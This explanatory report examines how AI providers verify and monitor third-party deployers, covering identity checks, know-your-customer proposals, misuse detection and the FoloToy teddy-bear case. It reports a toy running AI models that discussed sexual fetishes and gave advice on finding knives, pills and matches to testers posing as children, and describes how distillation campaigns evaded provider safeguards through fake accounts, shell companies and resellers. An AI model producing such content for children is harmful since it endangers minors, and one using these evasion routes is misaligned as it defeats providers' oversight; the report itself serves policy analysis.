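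Failing OpenAI's verification has milder consequences than failing a bank's. A bank normally won't open an account for a company it cannot verify, while a developer that fails OpenAI's check keeps its existing access but cannot get more. The check therefore applies only to particular products and features, and the developer of a companion app that works well on an older model may never have to pass it.

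Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents in mid-April 2026, when TechRadar covered the change in *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it is introducing identity and business verification "for a few use cases". It may ask customers for verification when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of what it calls routine integrity checks. Individuals need a physical identity document and may also need to take a selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, carries out the checks.

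Press coverage gave the impression that these checks concern people who chat with Claude on their own accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quoted a spokesperson as saying they affected a "small subset of users" with flagged accounts. The new privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to consumer accounts and expressly excludes the developer platform, where deployers rent the model.

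But that limit applies to the privacy policy, and Anthropic does verify some API customers. The help page on verification doesn't exclude the API, and it asks for a business registration number, which would make little sense if only individuals had to comply. API customers can also apply for Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* directs applicants to the same page. In a February 2026 report on distillation, Anthropic also promised "strengthened verification for educational and startup accounts", as quoted in Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access*. Didit sells identity checks, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this.

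Anthropic does not describe any check that every API customer must pass. A toymaker that opens an ordinary account, pays by card and asks for nothing unusual could probably do business for years without submitting any documents.

### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

The strictest checks are in programmes that give approved customers access to abilities the provider withholds from everyone else. Cybersecurity is the main example. A request for code that exploits a known flaw looks the same whether it comes from a bank's security team or from a thief planning to rob the bank. A provider that reads only the request has to help both or refuse both, but information about the customer can let it tell them apart.

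By default, Claude's filters block a good deal of advanced security work, including some that is legitimate. An organisation can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have the filters relaxed. It gives its details and those of the person applying, describes its security work, and attests that it has certain security controls in place. Anthropic may or may not test whether it has those controls.

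The programme began with a single level of access and now has three, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Organisations that use the API or the Enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while independent researchers can get only the Defense access level. An approved customer must assign the permission to particular workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, so a firm can relax the filters for its security team without relaxing them for its customer-service bot.

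The review can be quick. A security researcher who writes for the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) had a request blocked one morning and was approved that afternoon. This speed is convenient for honest researchers, but it may mean that the review was not thorough. The newsletter also reports that on 30 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic's programme started, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders under its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

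Providers can evidently run something like a bank's procedure, with an application, a stated purpose, a risk tier and conditions, when they think a use is dangerous enough, as they have done for hacking. A companion app for teenagers needs no special ability from the model, so its maker has no reason to apply to such a programme, and nothing prompts the provider to ask who the users will be.

### Proposals for a legal duty

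In May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed adapting banks' know-your-customer rule to AI. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud their models run on. Whichever company deals directly with a customer, whether a model developer, an application developer or a cloud provider, would have to know that customer, at least for sensitive uses. The public should be able to tell when AI made the content it sees. Microsoft also wanted governments to license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft sells both cloud services and models. Its proposal set out principles without specifying exactly what a company should report or when, and Congress has not enacted it.

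Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The US government would require companies that rent out computing power to check customers who rent enough of it to train the most advanced models. The threshold would be an amount of computation, which the government would adjust over time, and ordinary customers would fall well below it. Compute providers would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

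Egan and Heim saw rented computing power as easier to control than chips. A government has little control over a chip once it leaves the country, whereas a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. A model provider has the same advantage over an offshore deployer. Their proposal remains an academic proposal, but part of it soon reappeared in an official one.

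The US Commerce Department published that proposal in January 2024 as a draft rule for sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or rented computing power, storage and networking. It contained two duties. The first would require American IaaS companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer and find its beneficial owners. The companies would certify to Commerce each year that they had a programme for doing this, and Commerce could restrict accounts connected with particular foreign countries or people.

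The other duty applied when a foreign customer's purchase could let it train a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The IaaS company would report to Commerce the customer's identity and facts about the training run, including its estimated size and expected start and finish. A Biden executive order of October 2023 had set a provisional threshold for such models at 10^26 computing operations.

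The public could comment on the draft until the end of April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without making it final. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that was the legal basis for the training reports. He left in place an order he had signed in January 2021, which was the basis for the identity checks.

A year later Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a bill to bring the checks back by statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated 11 January, would have required Commerce to write rules within 180 days of enactment. American IaaS companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using the service, the company would have had to pass the verification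 to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. "Specified foreign entity" is a term from tax law that covers, among others, companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If Commerce found that a customer with such an association was using the service for malicious cyber activity, Commerce would have had to ban that customer.

The bill Gottheimer introduced that summer no longer seems to include the duty. The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes it as a bill "to provide for exceptions for notifications to the United States Government". The record lists John Moolenaar, a Republican, as a co-sponsor and links to the part of federal law that restricts when online services may disclose their customers' communications and records. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026),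 from Josh Gottheimer's office, explains that the bill would let cloud companies *voluntarily* report to Commerce suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. At present a company that did so might break the law.

Moolenaar, however, says in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that the same bill "will require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are. The official title and the sponsor's explanation both support the voluntary reading, and Moolenaar's words would fit the January draft better. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on 30 June 2026.

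A related bill has made more progress. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology, which Commerce does not currently treat as an export. The bill would extend Commerce's licensing powers. It would not by itself require customer checks, but a cloud company can hardly apply for a licence to serve a customer without knowing who the customer is. In November 2026 Commerce issued its own rule on remote access to advanced chips.

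All the American government proposals target foreign rivals and cyberattacks. Some would still have affected an offshore toymaker, because its own server may well run on an American cloud. Under the 2024 draft rule, the cloud company would have had to learn the toymaker's name, address and beneficial owners. It would not have had to ask whether the customer sold toys, or report anything to the company whose AI model the toys used.

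The draft rule probably would not have bound that model's provider either, at least for its API business. Commerce defined IaaS roughly as a service on which customers can run software they choose. A deployer that sends text to Claude and gets text back is using Anthropic's software, so the API probably falls outside the definition.

### From computing power to model access

Legislators could extend the duty to companies that sell access to models by adapting the cloud proposals. They would have to change most of the design, as well as the name of the business that has to comply, because the customers are so different.

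A training run that reached the old threshold of 10^26 operations would cost a customer about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. This assumes the customer used Nvidia's H100, the standard chip when Commerce wrote its draft, which might perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. At that rate, the run would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A companion app might have 1,000 teenage users who each send 50 messages a day. If each exchange uses 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text), because the app resends much of the earlier conversation each time, the app uses 100 million tokens a day. At 20 cents per million tokens, that costs $20 a day, or $7,300 a year. At these illustrative prices, it would take about 19,000 such apps to bring in as much money as the single training run.

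If a proper review costs $200 in staff time, the expense would be negligible for a $139 million contract. It would be nearly 3% of the provider's annual revenue from the companion app, and more than a year's revenue from a student who spends $10 a month. The total depends on how many customers the law covers. Reviewing the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023 would have cost $3.6 million, which Microsoft could easily afford. Reviewing the four million developers who OpenAI said in October 2025 had built with its technology would cost $800 million. A duty to review every customer is therefore implausible, and a law would have to limit it to the customers who matter.

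The size of a customer's purchases does that job reasonably well for computing power, since training the most capable models has taken enormous amounts of it and few customers buy that much. It works badly for model access, because a harmless tool that summarises invoices for a large company may use a thousand times as many tokens as the companion app. A spending threshold high enough to exempt most small developers would also exempt the app.

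A law could make a model's capabilities the trigger for customer checks, as the cybersecurity programmes do. That would suit hacking and weapons research, where the danger comes from what the model can do. It would suit toys less well, because a talking teddy bear can say something harmful to a six-year-old even if it runs on a cheap, weak model.

For most offshore consumer products, the better trigger for checks would be the product's use and audience. A provider could ask every new developer whether the product is for minors, as Anthropic already does, and perhaps whether it offers companionship or medical advice. Asking would cost almost nothing, even with four million developers. Most would answer no and continue as usual. Those who answered yes would have to provide a registration number, the name of a responsible person and a description of their safeguards before selling the product.

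Asking developers about their products would be useful even though they can lie, because a model provider can compare their answers with the traffic. A cloud company often knows little about what its customer is computing. But if a developer says its product is for adults and the model provider then sees thousands of conversations about homework and bedtime, the provider has good reason to check further. A false answer would also give the provider a clear ground for terminating the developer's access, since it would not have to prove that any particular conversation broke a rule.

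It also matters whether the law means the provider's customer or the end user. For example, in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic therefore suspended both models for every user on 12 June, and restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the order.

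Better passport checks at sign-up would not have solved Anthropic's problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in its guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that the order reached people who used the models indirectly, through API connections built into other companies' tools. Even an American deployer could have been a problem if it had one foreign employee. To obey such a rule without shutting everyone out, the provider would need its deployers to check the nationality of their own users and staff, and would have to trust the results, which is far more than a duty to know the deployer would require.

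### What the checks cost, and how to get round them

Identity checks create new files of sensitive data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic may collect templates of facial geometry, which some American state laws may treat as biometric information. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic neither copies them to its own systems nor trains models on them. Those are sensible precautions, but the files could still be exposed by a breach at the contractor. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

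In *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects Anthropic to benefit from being able to track each user's activity more easily, which is also what worries people about the checks. It also expects Anthropic to have trouble defending the promised privacy safeguards and running an appeals process that seems fair to a very large number of users.

The privacy objection is much stronger for people than for companies. A deployer's name, address and registration number are often public already, and the one person who shows a passport is acting for a business that wants to sell to the public. The girl in Athens would not have to show anything. Her privacy would be affected if the law also required providers to report suspicious customers, because the evidence against a companion app would consist largely of its users' conversations. Unlike a bank's report, which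 contains payments, a model provider's might include what a sixteen-year-old told her AI companion. Any reporting duty ought to start with facts about the deployer and exclude conversations unless an authority has grounds to demand them.

Identity checks burden small developers abroad more than large ones at home. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, describes an attempt to verify with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then matched the account to the English name on a passport but could not try again, and support sent what looked like automated replies. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result, though some applicants may get a retry or an appeal. A single complaint can't show how common this problem is, but an American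 company with a lawyer and an account manager is unlikely to get stuck for this reason.

Forrester suggests that some customers who find the checks too much trouble will move to companies that don't ask for documents, or will run a model on their own machines. A law requiring every provider in a country to check its customers would stop them from avoiding the checks by switching between domestic providers, but not from downloading an open-weight model. The law could make the checks easier for honest developers by letting them verify once and use the result with several providers, and by accepting documents from any country whose companies the provider is willing to serve.

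For people with something to hide, setting up a shell company, one with no real business of its own, is easier than leaving. The company can have a genuine registration number and address, and a director with a genuine passport who follows someone else's instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic could verify every item they list for such a company and still not know who controls it. This problem matters most for Anthropic because of its ownership rule, yet Anthropic does not list ownership among the facts an organisation must supply. Perhaps it asks some customers privately or buys the information from a data company.

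A customer's owners are hard to look up independently. Many offshore jurisdictions keep ownership records from the public, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that had opened European ownership registers to everyone. A provider can still require a customer to name its owners. The customer may lie, but a real person has to sign the form, and a false answer can be grounds for terminating the customer's access immediately.

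Banking's record gives some reason to doubt that firms will follow a duty to identify their customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used false names to email more than 3,700 firms that set up shell companies, in 182 countries, asking for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. Many of these firms already have a legal duty to identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. Firms in the classic tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. If AI providers had a similar duty, someone would need to test whether they follow it, perhaps by signing up under false names.

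An identity check may be worth having even if a determined fraudster can beat it. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation. If a toymaker lost its account and wanted to return under a new name, a possibility Landymore raises about FoloToy, it would have to find a new person to show a passport each time, at least for products that require verification. Where sign-up requires only an email address and a card, a new email address and another card would be enough.

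Resellers are harder to deal with, because even a perfect check on a reseller does not identify the deployers behind it. OpenAI learns from its new approval rule which platforms pass on access, but not who uses them. For cloud services, the 2024 draft rule would have required American companies to make sure that their foreign resellers ran identity checks of the same standard, and to stop dealing with any that did not. A model provider could write the same condition into its contracts without waiting for a law, and ask each reseller for a list of the deployers whose products are for children.

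## How providers detect breaches of their rules

Providers can learn about a product from its API traffic, including details the developer left out at sign-up. A toymaker that never mentioned children, for example, will still send children's conversations through the API once its toys are on sale. Software reads most of the traffic because staff could not keep up with millions of conversations a day. Staff usually review conversations later, when the software flags something or an outsider complains.

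### Filters on requests and answers

A classifier typically scores each request or answer by how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category, such as instructions for making a weapon. The provider chooses the score at which it acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process that the company introduced with GPT-5. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If a deployer repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the high-risk requests continue, usually for seven days, it stops the deployer's access to the model.

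OpenAI can also act against one user of an app if the deployer attaches a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that always stands for the same user without naming her. OpenAI can then delay her answers while it runs more checks, or block her from its models. It recommends these codes but doesn't require them. Deployers have a good reason to use them, because OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation if suspected hacking passes a threshold and the deployer has supplied no codes. This system depends on the deployer's honesty, since the deployer assigns the codes and has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

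OpenAI's published procedures are most detailed for weapons and hacking. *Safety checks* lists only biology and chemistry as grounds for blocking individual users. OpenAI told PIRG that it also runs classifiers to protect minors, but *Safety checks* does not say how many alarming conversations with a child would lead OpenAI to warn a toymaker.

Filters detect breaches of rules about content better than breaches of rules about use. A filter can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent whoever asks for it. But when an overseas contractor uses a model to rank job applicants, a filter can't detect whether a qualified person reviewed the ranking, as Anthropic's policy requires, because the review happens after the text has left the API.

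### Patterns across accounts

Some breaches don't show in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A provider has to keep the requests and compare them to recognise the series. Anthropic therefore began keeping requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days when it released them on 9 June 2026. This applied even to customers whose arrangements had previously ruled out storage.

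Detection by pattern is best documented for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of extracting more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts broke Anthropic's territorial rules and its ban on training competing models.

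The average was roughly 700 exchanges per account. A companion app with 1,000 users who each send 50 messages a day would produce that many in about twenty minutes, so a typical account would not have stood out by volume. The requests also looked ordinary. One kind asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic noticed that variations of such prompts were arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some accounts shared payment methods and kept to the same timing. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers by matching network addresses and other technical details, without needing a court order, a treaty or help from the Chinese authorities.

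Detection came late, though. Of the three campaigns, Anthropic describes only MiniMax's as caught while still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, dates such activity against American models to at least late 2024, more than a year before Anthropic's report. The providers may have noticed some of it well before they published anything, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

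In its February report Anthropic also announced better detection and stricter checks on the types of account that the campaigns had exploited most. A larger campaign followed within two months. According to a Taiwanese report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), Anthropic told two US senators in June that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. Anthropic identified this campaign within weeks of its last recorded day, so detection may have become faster even though prevention had failed. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises another outlet's story, puts the total attributed to one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges by September.

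PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models* reports that in 2025 Google found and disrupted attempts to copy its models from researchers and companies around the world, not just in China. These figures don't show the share of campaigns that providers miss, because a provider can count only the ones it finds.

Providers are also unusually likely to detect distillation. Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to look for it, and copying a model takes an enormous amount of repetitive traffic. A companion app that encourages a teenager's eating disorder sends conversations that look ordinary, and it pays its bills. Anthropic's success in finding 24,000 fraudulent accounts is therefore weak evidence that it would find such an app.

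### False alarms and the people who check them

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 break its rules. Its detector catches 95% of the rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who break the rules | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Customers who keep the rules | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

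Suppose a provider has a million customers, of whom 1,000 break its rules, and its detector flags 95% of the offenders and 1% of the honest customers. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags would be right, or 8.7%, because honest customers outnumber offenders by 999 to 1. If the provider automatically banned every flagged customer, it would cut off more than ten honest businesses for each offender it stopped, and it would miss 50 other offenders. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a thousand.

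A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. Running another detector of the same accuracy on the flagged customers would then leave about 900 offenders and 100 honest customers, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, both tests often wrongly flag an honest customer because of the same feature of its product.

In a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) reported that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service had blocked an entire application for possible breaches of its content policy. Alvarez suspected that medical students using the application might have triggered the block by uploading study material with explicit medical terms. This is only the customer's account. If the guess is right, waiting to see whether the flags continued would not have cleared the application, because medical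 students study anatomy regularly and would have kept triggering them.

A person could clear a wrongly flagged deployer by looking at its application. At twenty minutes per flag, checking all 10,940 customers would take about 3,650 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. A large provider can afford that, so cost doesn't justify cutting off deployers without human review. Where waiting would be dangerous, the provider can suspend the account first and review it straight afterwards. OpenAI does something similar for suspected hacking, temporarily limiting access while it reviews the activity, and admits that it sometimes flags legitimate security work. There are far too many single requests for people to check, but wrongly refusing one does much less harm than closing a business's account.

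Asking customers about their products at sign-up would also make the same detector more useful. If 10,000 customers said their products were for children, and 1,000 of them broke the rules, the detector would flag 950 of the offenders and 90 of the companies that followed the rules, so about 91% of its flags would be right.

Human review reduces users' privacy, because a reviewer may have to read what they told the app. Anthropic says its staff cannot by default read stored conversations with the models covered by its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in controlled circumstances, such as when Anthropic's software has flagged the content, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

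### What the traffic leaves out

The deployer's instructions to the model pass through the provider's API and can reveal what the product is and who it is for, for example if they tell the model to play a teddy bear for four-year-olds. The toy's box, app-store listing and advertisements don't pass through the API, so a provider would have to look for them. Even marketing on a provider's own site can escape enforcement. In January 2024 OpenAI opened its GPT Store, where users could find customised versions of ChatGPT. Within two days it held hundreds of "AI girlfriend" bots, which OpenAI's policy at the time forbade, according to *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level*, a February 2024 report from the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

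The provider usually has to guess users' ages. A conversation about homework suggests that the user is a child, but the user may be a parent or a teacher. Even if the deployer knows a user's age, it doesn't have to include it in an ordinary request to the provider.

Gradual harm is even harder to detect. Over three months, a companion might persuade the girl in Athens to stop seeing her friends without writing one message that a filter would flag. Her app resends some of the earlier conversation with each request, so the provider may see the last few days at once, but it is unlikely to see all three months. Stored records may not help either. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to its *Your data*. Anthropic by default stores no API conversations except those with its most capable models, which fall under the 30-day rule, according to its *API and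 data retention*. A companion app may well use a cheaper model. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, but none of these would be flagged.

Resellers limit what a provider can see by mixing the traffic of many customers. While investigating distillation, Anthropic found a network in which one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with unrelated ones. Legitimate cloud companies also limit what the provider sees. When a deployer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company processes the data. Even conversations under the 30-day rule stay in the cloud company's systems, so Anthropic does not hold the records it would need to compare.

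Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores none of their requests or answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A filter still checks each request as it arrives, but OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge every interaction separately. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, so they do part of their own monitoring.

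The two companies competed over this arrangement in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI announced on 19 August. OpenAI's software compares related interactions in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of any risk it finds. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) says the announcement followed pushback from enterprises. The 30-day rule remains the default for Anthropic's most capable models, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible customers may temporarily use the Fable models for their own internal business applications without storage.

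The systems differ in who receives the alert. In Anthropic's system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. That works well for a bank whose employee's password has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. But if the customer's own product breaks the rules, the alert goes to the offender. OpenAI's system also sends the customer full alerts, but OpenAI receives a signal it can act on as well.

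This weakness probably matters little for a small company in Belize. OpenAI gives zero data retention only to customers it has approved, and Anthropic designed its new system with banks and other large companies. Anthropic's default of storing no conversations is a larger gap for an unknown deployer that uses one of its cheaper models.

### Tips from outside

Someone who buys an AI teddy bear can read the box and talk to the bear, and so learn much that the provider can't learn from its traffic. PIRG's researchers did this before OpenAI acted against FoloToy. A journalist or campaigner can also test a product for weeks, pose as a child, and publish the results, which gives the provider a reason to respond quickly.

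Other companies also give tips. Anthropic says industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped it confirm who was behind some of the distillation campaigns. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are cooperating against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft. They could warn each other about dangerous toys in the same way, but they have less to lose from a dangerous toy than from a copied model.

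Users know most about a product but have the least contact with the provider. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company combines automatic detection with user reports on parts of its own Claude.ai service. But someone who uses a deployer's app will normally complain to the deployer. The Center for American Progress pointed out in February 2024 that a deployer breaking the provider's rules has no incentive to pass the complaint on.

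Its report recommended that anyone who uses a product built on a model should be able to report a problem to both the deployer and the model's developer, and that deployers should disclose which model they use. It also recommended that developers enforce their existing policies, employ enough staff to do so, and publish figures on violations. Developers should switch safety filters on by default and make deployers justify turning them off. If a developer lets a deployer turn them off, it should store that deployer's traffic for a period agreed by the industry.

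About six months later, the Center for American Progress followed up with *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (late summer or autumn 2024), which reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. None had made the recommended changes. All six offered safety tools, but only Microsoft reviewed and approved requests to weaken its abuse monitoring. The review covered only published policies, so it could not show how much enforcement the companies were doing privately.

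That finding is two years old and partly out of date. OpenAI has published its sequence of warnings and cut-offs and now lets deployers retrieve warning and deactivation notices through its API. It also requires approval before a customer can keep its content out of the abuse logs. Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals but doesn't separate deployers from ordinary users. Its 30-day rule resembles the storage that the think tank wanted, but it depends on the model's capability, while the think tank's recommendation concerned deployers that had switched off their filters.

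Providers seem to have made less progress on complaints. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends codes for identifying users who misbehave, but does not recommend that deployers forward complaints from users harmed by the product. Users may not know which provider to complain to. Yet a reporting button may be the cheapest of the think tank's proposals, and it intrudes least on privacy. With a button, the girl in Athens could choose to send the provider her age and three months of conversation, and the provider could find out what had happened to her without storing everyone else's conversations.

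## What happens when a deployer is cut off

A provider that catches a deployer breaking its rules can warn the deployer, slow its traffic, suspend or terminate its account, or sue. OpenAI usually uses the milder penalties with toymakers. It told Mashable that it either warns or suspends a developer when it learns that the developer's children's product violates its policies, according to *ChatGPT in children's toys* (2026), Creative Collaboration's repost of the Mashable article.

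### From a warning to a lawsuit

A deployer that fixes the problem after a warning loses nothing. Warnings suit companies that have made a mistake, such as a tutoring service whose bot has started recommending crash diets. They also help the provider later, because a deployer that carries on after a warning can't claim it didn't know about the problem.

A rate limit caps the number of requests a deployer may send each minute. Providers set these limits for all customers to share out computing capacity, and can lower a deployer's limit as a penalty. The companion app with 1,000 users from the earlier examples makes about 35 requests a minute on average. If the provider capped it at 10, roughly 70% of its requests would fail or have to wait. That would annoy the app's users, but the conversations that got through could be as harmful as before. Rate limits work better against spam and distillation,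 because much of the harm from those depends on volume.

A suspended deployer gets no answers from the model, so its product stops working unless it has another model ready. The provider can set conditions for lifting the suspension, such as better filters or an age check, and the deployer has a reason to meet them.

Termination removes a deployer's reason to comply, because the provider has nothing more to offer or threaten. The provider also no longer sees the conversations. Termination can therefore leave it with less influence over the product than suspension would, despite being the harsher penalty. In practice, the line between the two is blurred, because a provider may announce a "suspension" without an end date and never lift it.

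A lawsuit is slow and expensive, so it makes sense only when the provider wants to do something it can't do alone, such as recover money or stop people who have no account to close.

### The bear from Singapore

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy is the best-documented case of a provider cutting off an offshore deployer. FoloToy sold Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside, through its website as a friend for "both kids and adults". Owners could choose which AI model the bear used, and the default was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

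On 13 November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund published its annual toy safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. For the report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four toys with AI chatbots, of a kind marketed for children aged 3 to 12. Some of the toys had guardrails that worked fairly well, but those of one toy, Kumma, broke down. When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and brought up others that the researchers had not mentioned. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it gave advice on where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches, as Fox News reported.

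The researchers were adults trying to make the toy fail. According to *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended*, a CNN story published by CP24, they acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to use the word that started the sexual conversations or to ask the same follow-up questions. But that doesn't excuse a toy that raises such subjects by itself.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day for violating its policies, PIRG announced on 14 November. OpenAI's spokesperson cited its rule against using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize" anyone under 18 (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). FoloToy, which had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then halted sales of all its toys and began a safety audit (Landymore, *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*).

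FoloToy later stressed that no regulator had required the pause. "It was a choice," the company wrote in *Building AI Toys for Families*. It told Fox News that the pause came at the peak of the Christmas season and that the other toymakers in PIRG's tests had kept selling. This account is fair about regulators, but it omits that OpenAI had just cut off the bear's access to its default model.

The audit lasted about a week. On Monday 24 November, ten days after OpenAI's suspension became public, FoloToy announced that it was restarting sales. According to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, AFP found Kumma on the company's website at the old price, with OpenAI's chatbot replaced by one from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

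But FoloToy also offered OpenAI models, in addition to naming Coze as a supplier. The web page where owners choose Kumma's model listed two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore inferred that the suspension was already over. Neither company answered his questions about it.

FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told NBC News that the bear ran partly on GPT-5. In December, an OpenAI spokesperson denied this and told NBC that FoloToy was still banned. *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post, quotes both statements.

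Two American senators also wrote to FoloToy and five other toymakers on 17 December to demand an account of their safeguards (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys*, 2025), but such a letter cannot compel a company in Singapore to do anything.

The dispute about the model continued into 2026. In January, OpenAI told Mashable that it had not reversed the suspension, and Wang did not respond when Mashable asked whether Kumma still used ChatGPT. In March, PIRG reported that FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, and OpenAI repeated that FoloToy's access remained revoked, according to Landymore.

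### Which model answers the child?

The suspension, the halt in sales and the return to sale are well established because both companies confirmed their own parts in them. FoloToy also clearly listed GPT-5.1 as an option, but the listing does not show which model generates the bear's answers, and no published test has settled this.

Landymore gives three possible explanations: FoloToy may be lying about the model, it may have opened a new OpenAI account under another name, or it may be running one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Even in the last case, FoloToy's description would be wrong, because GPT-5.1 isn't an open-weight model.

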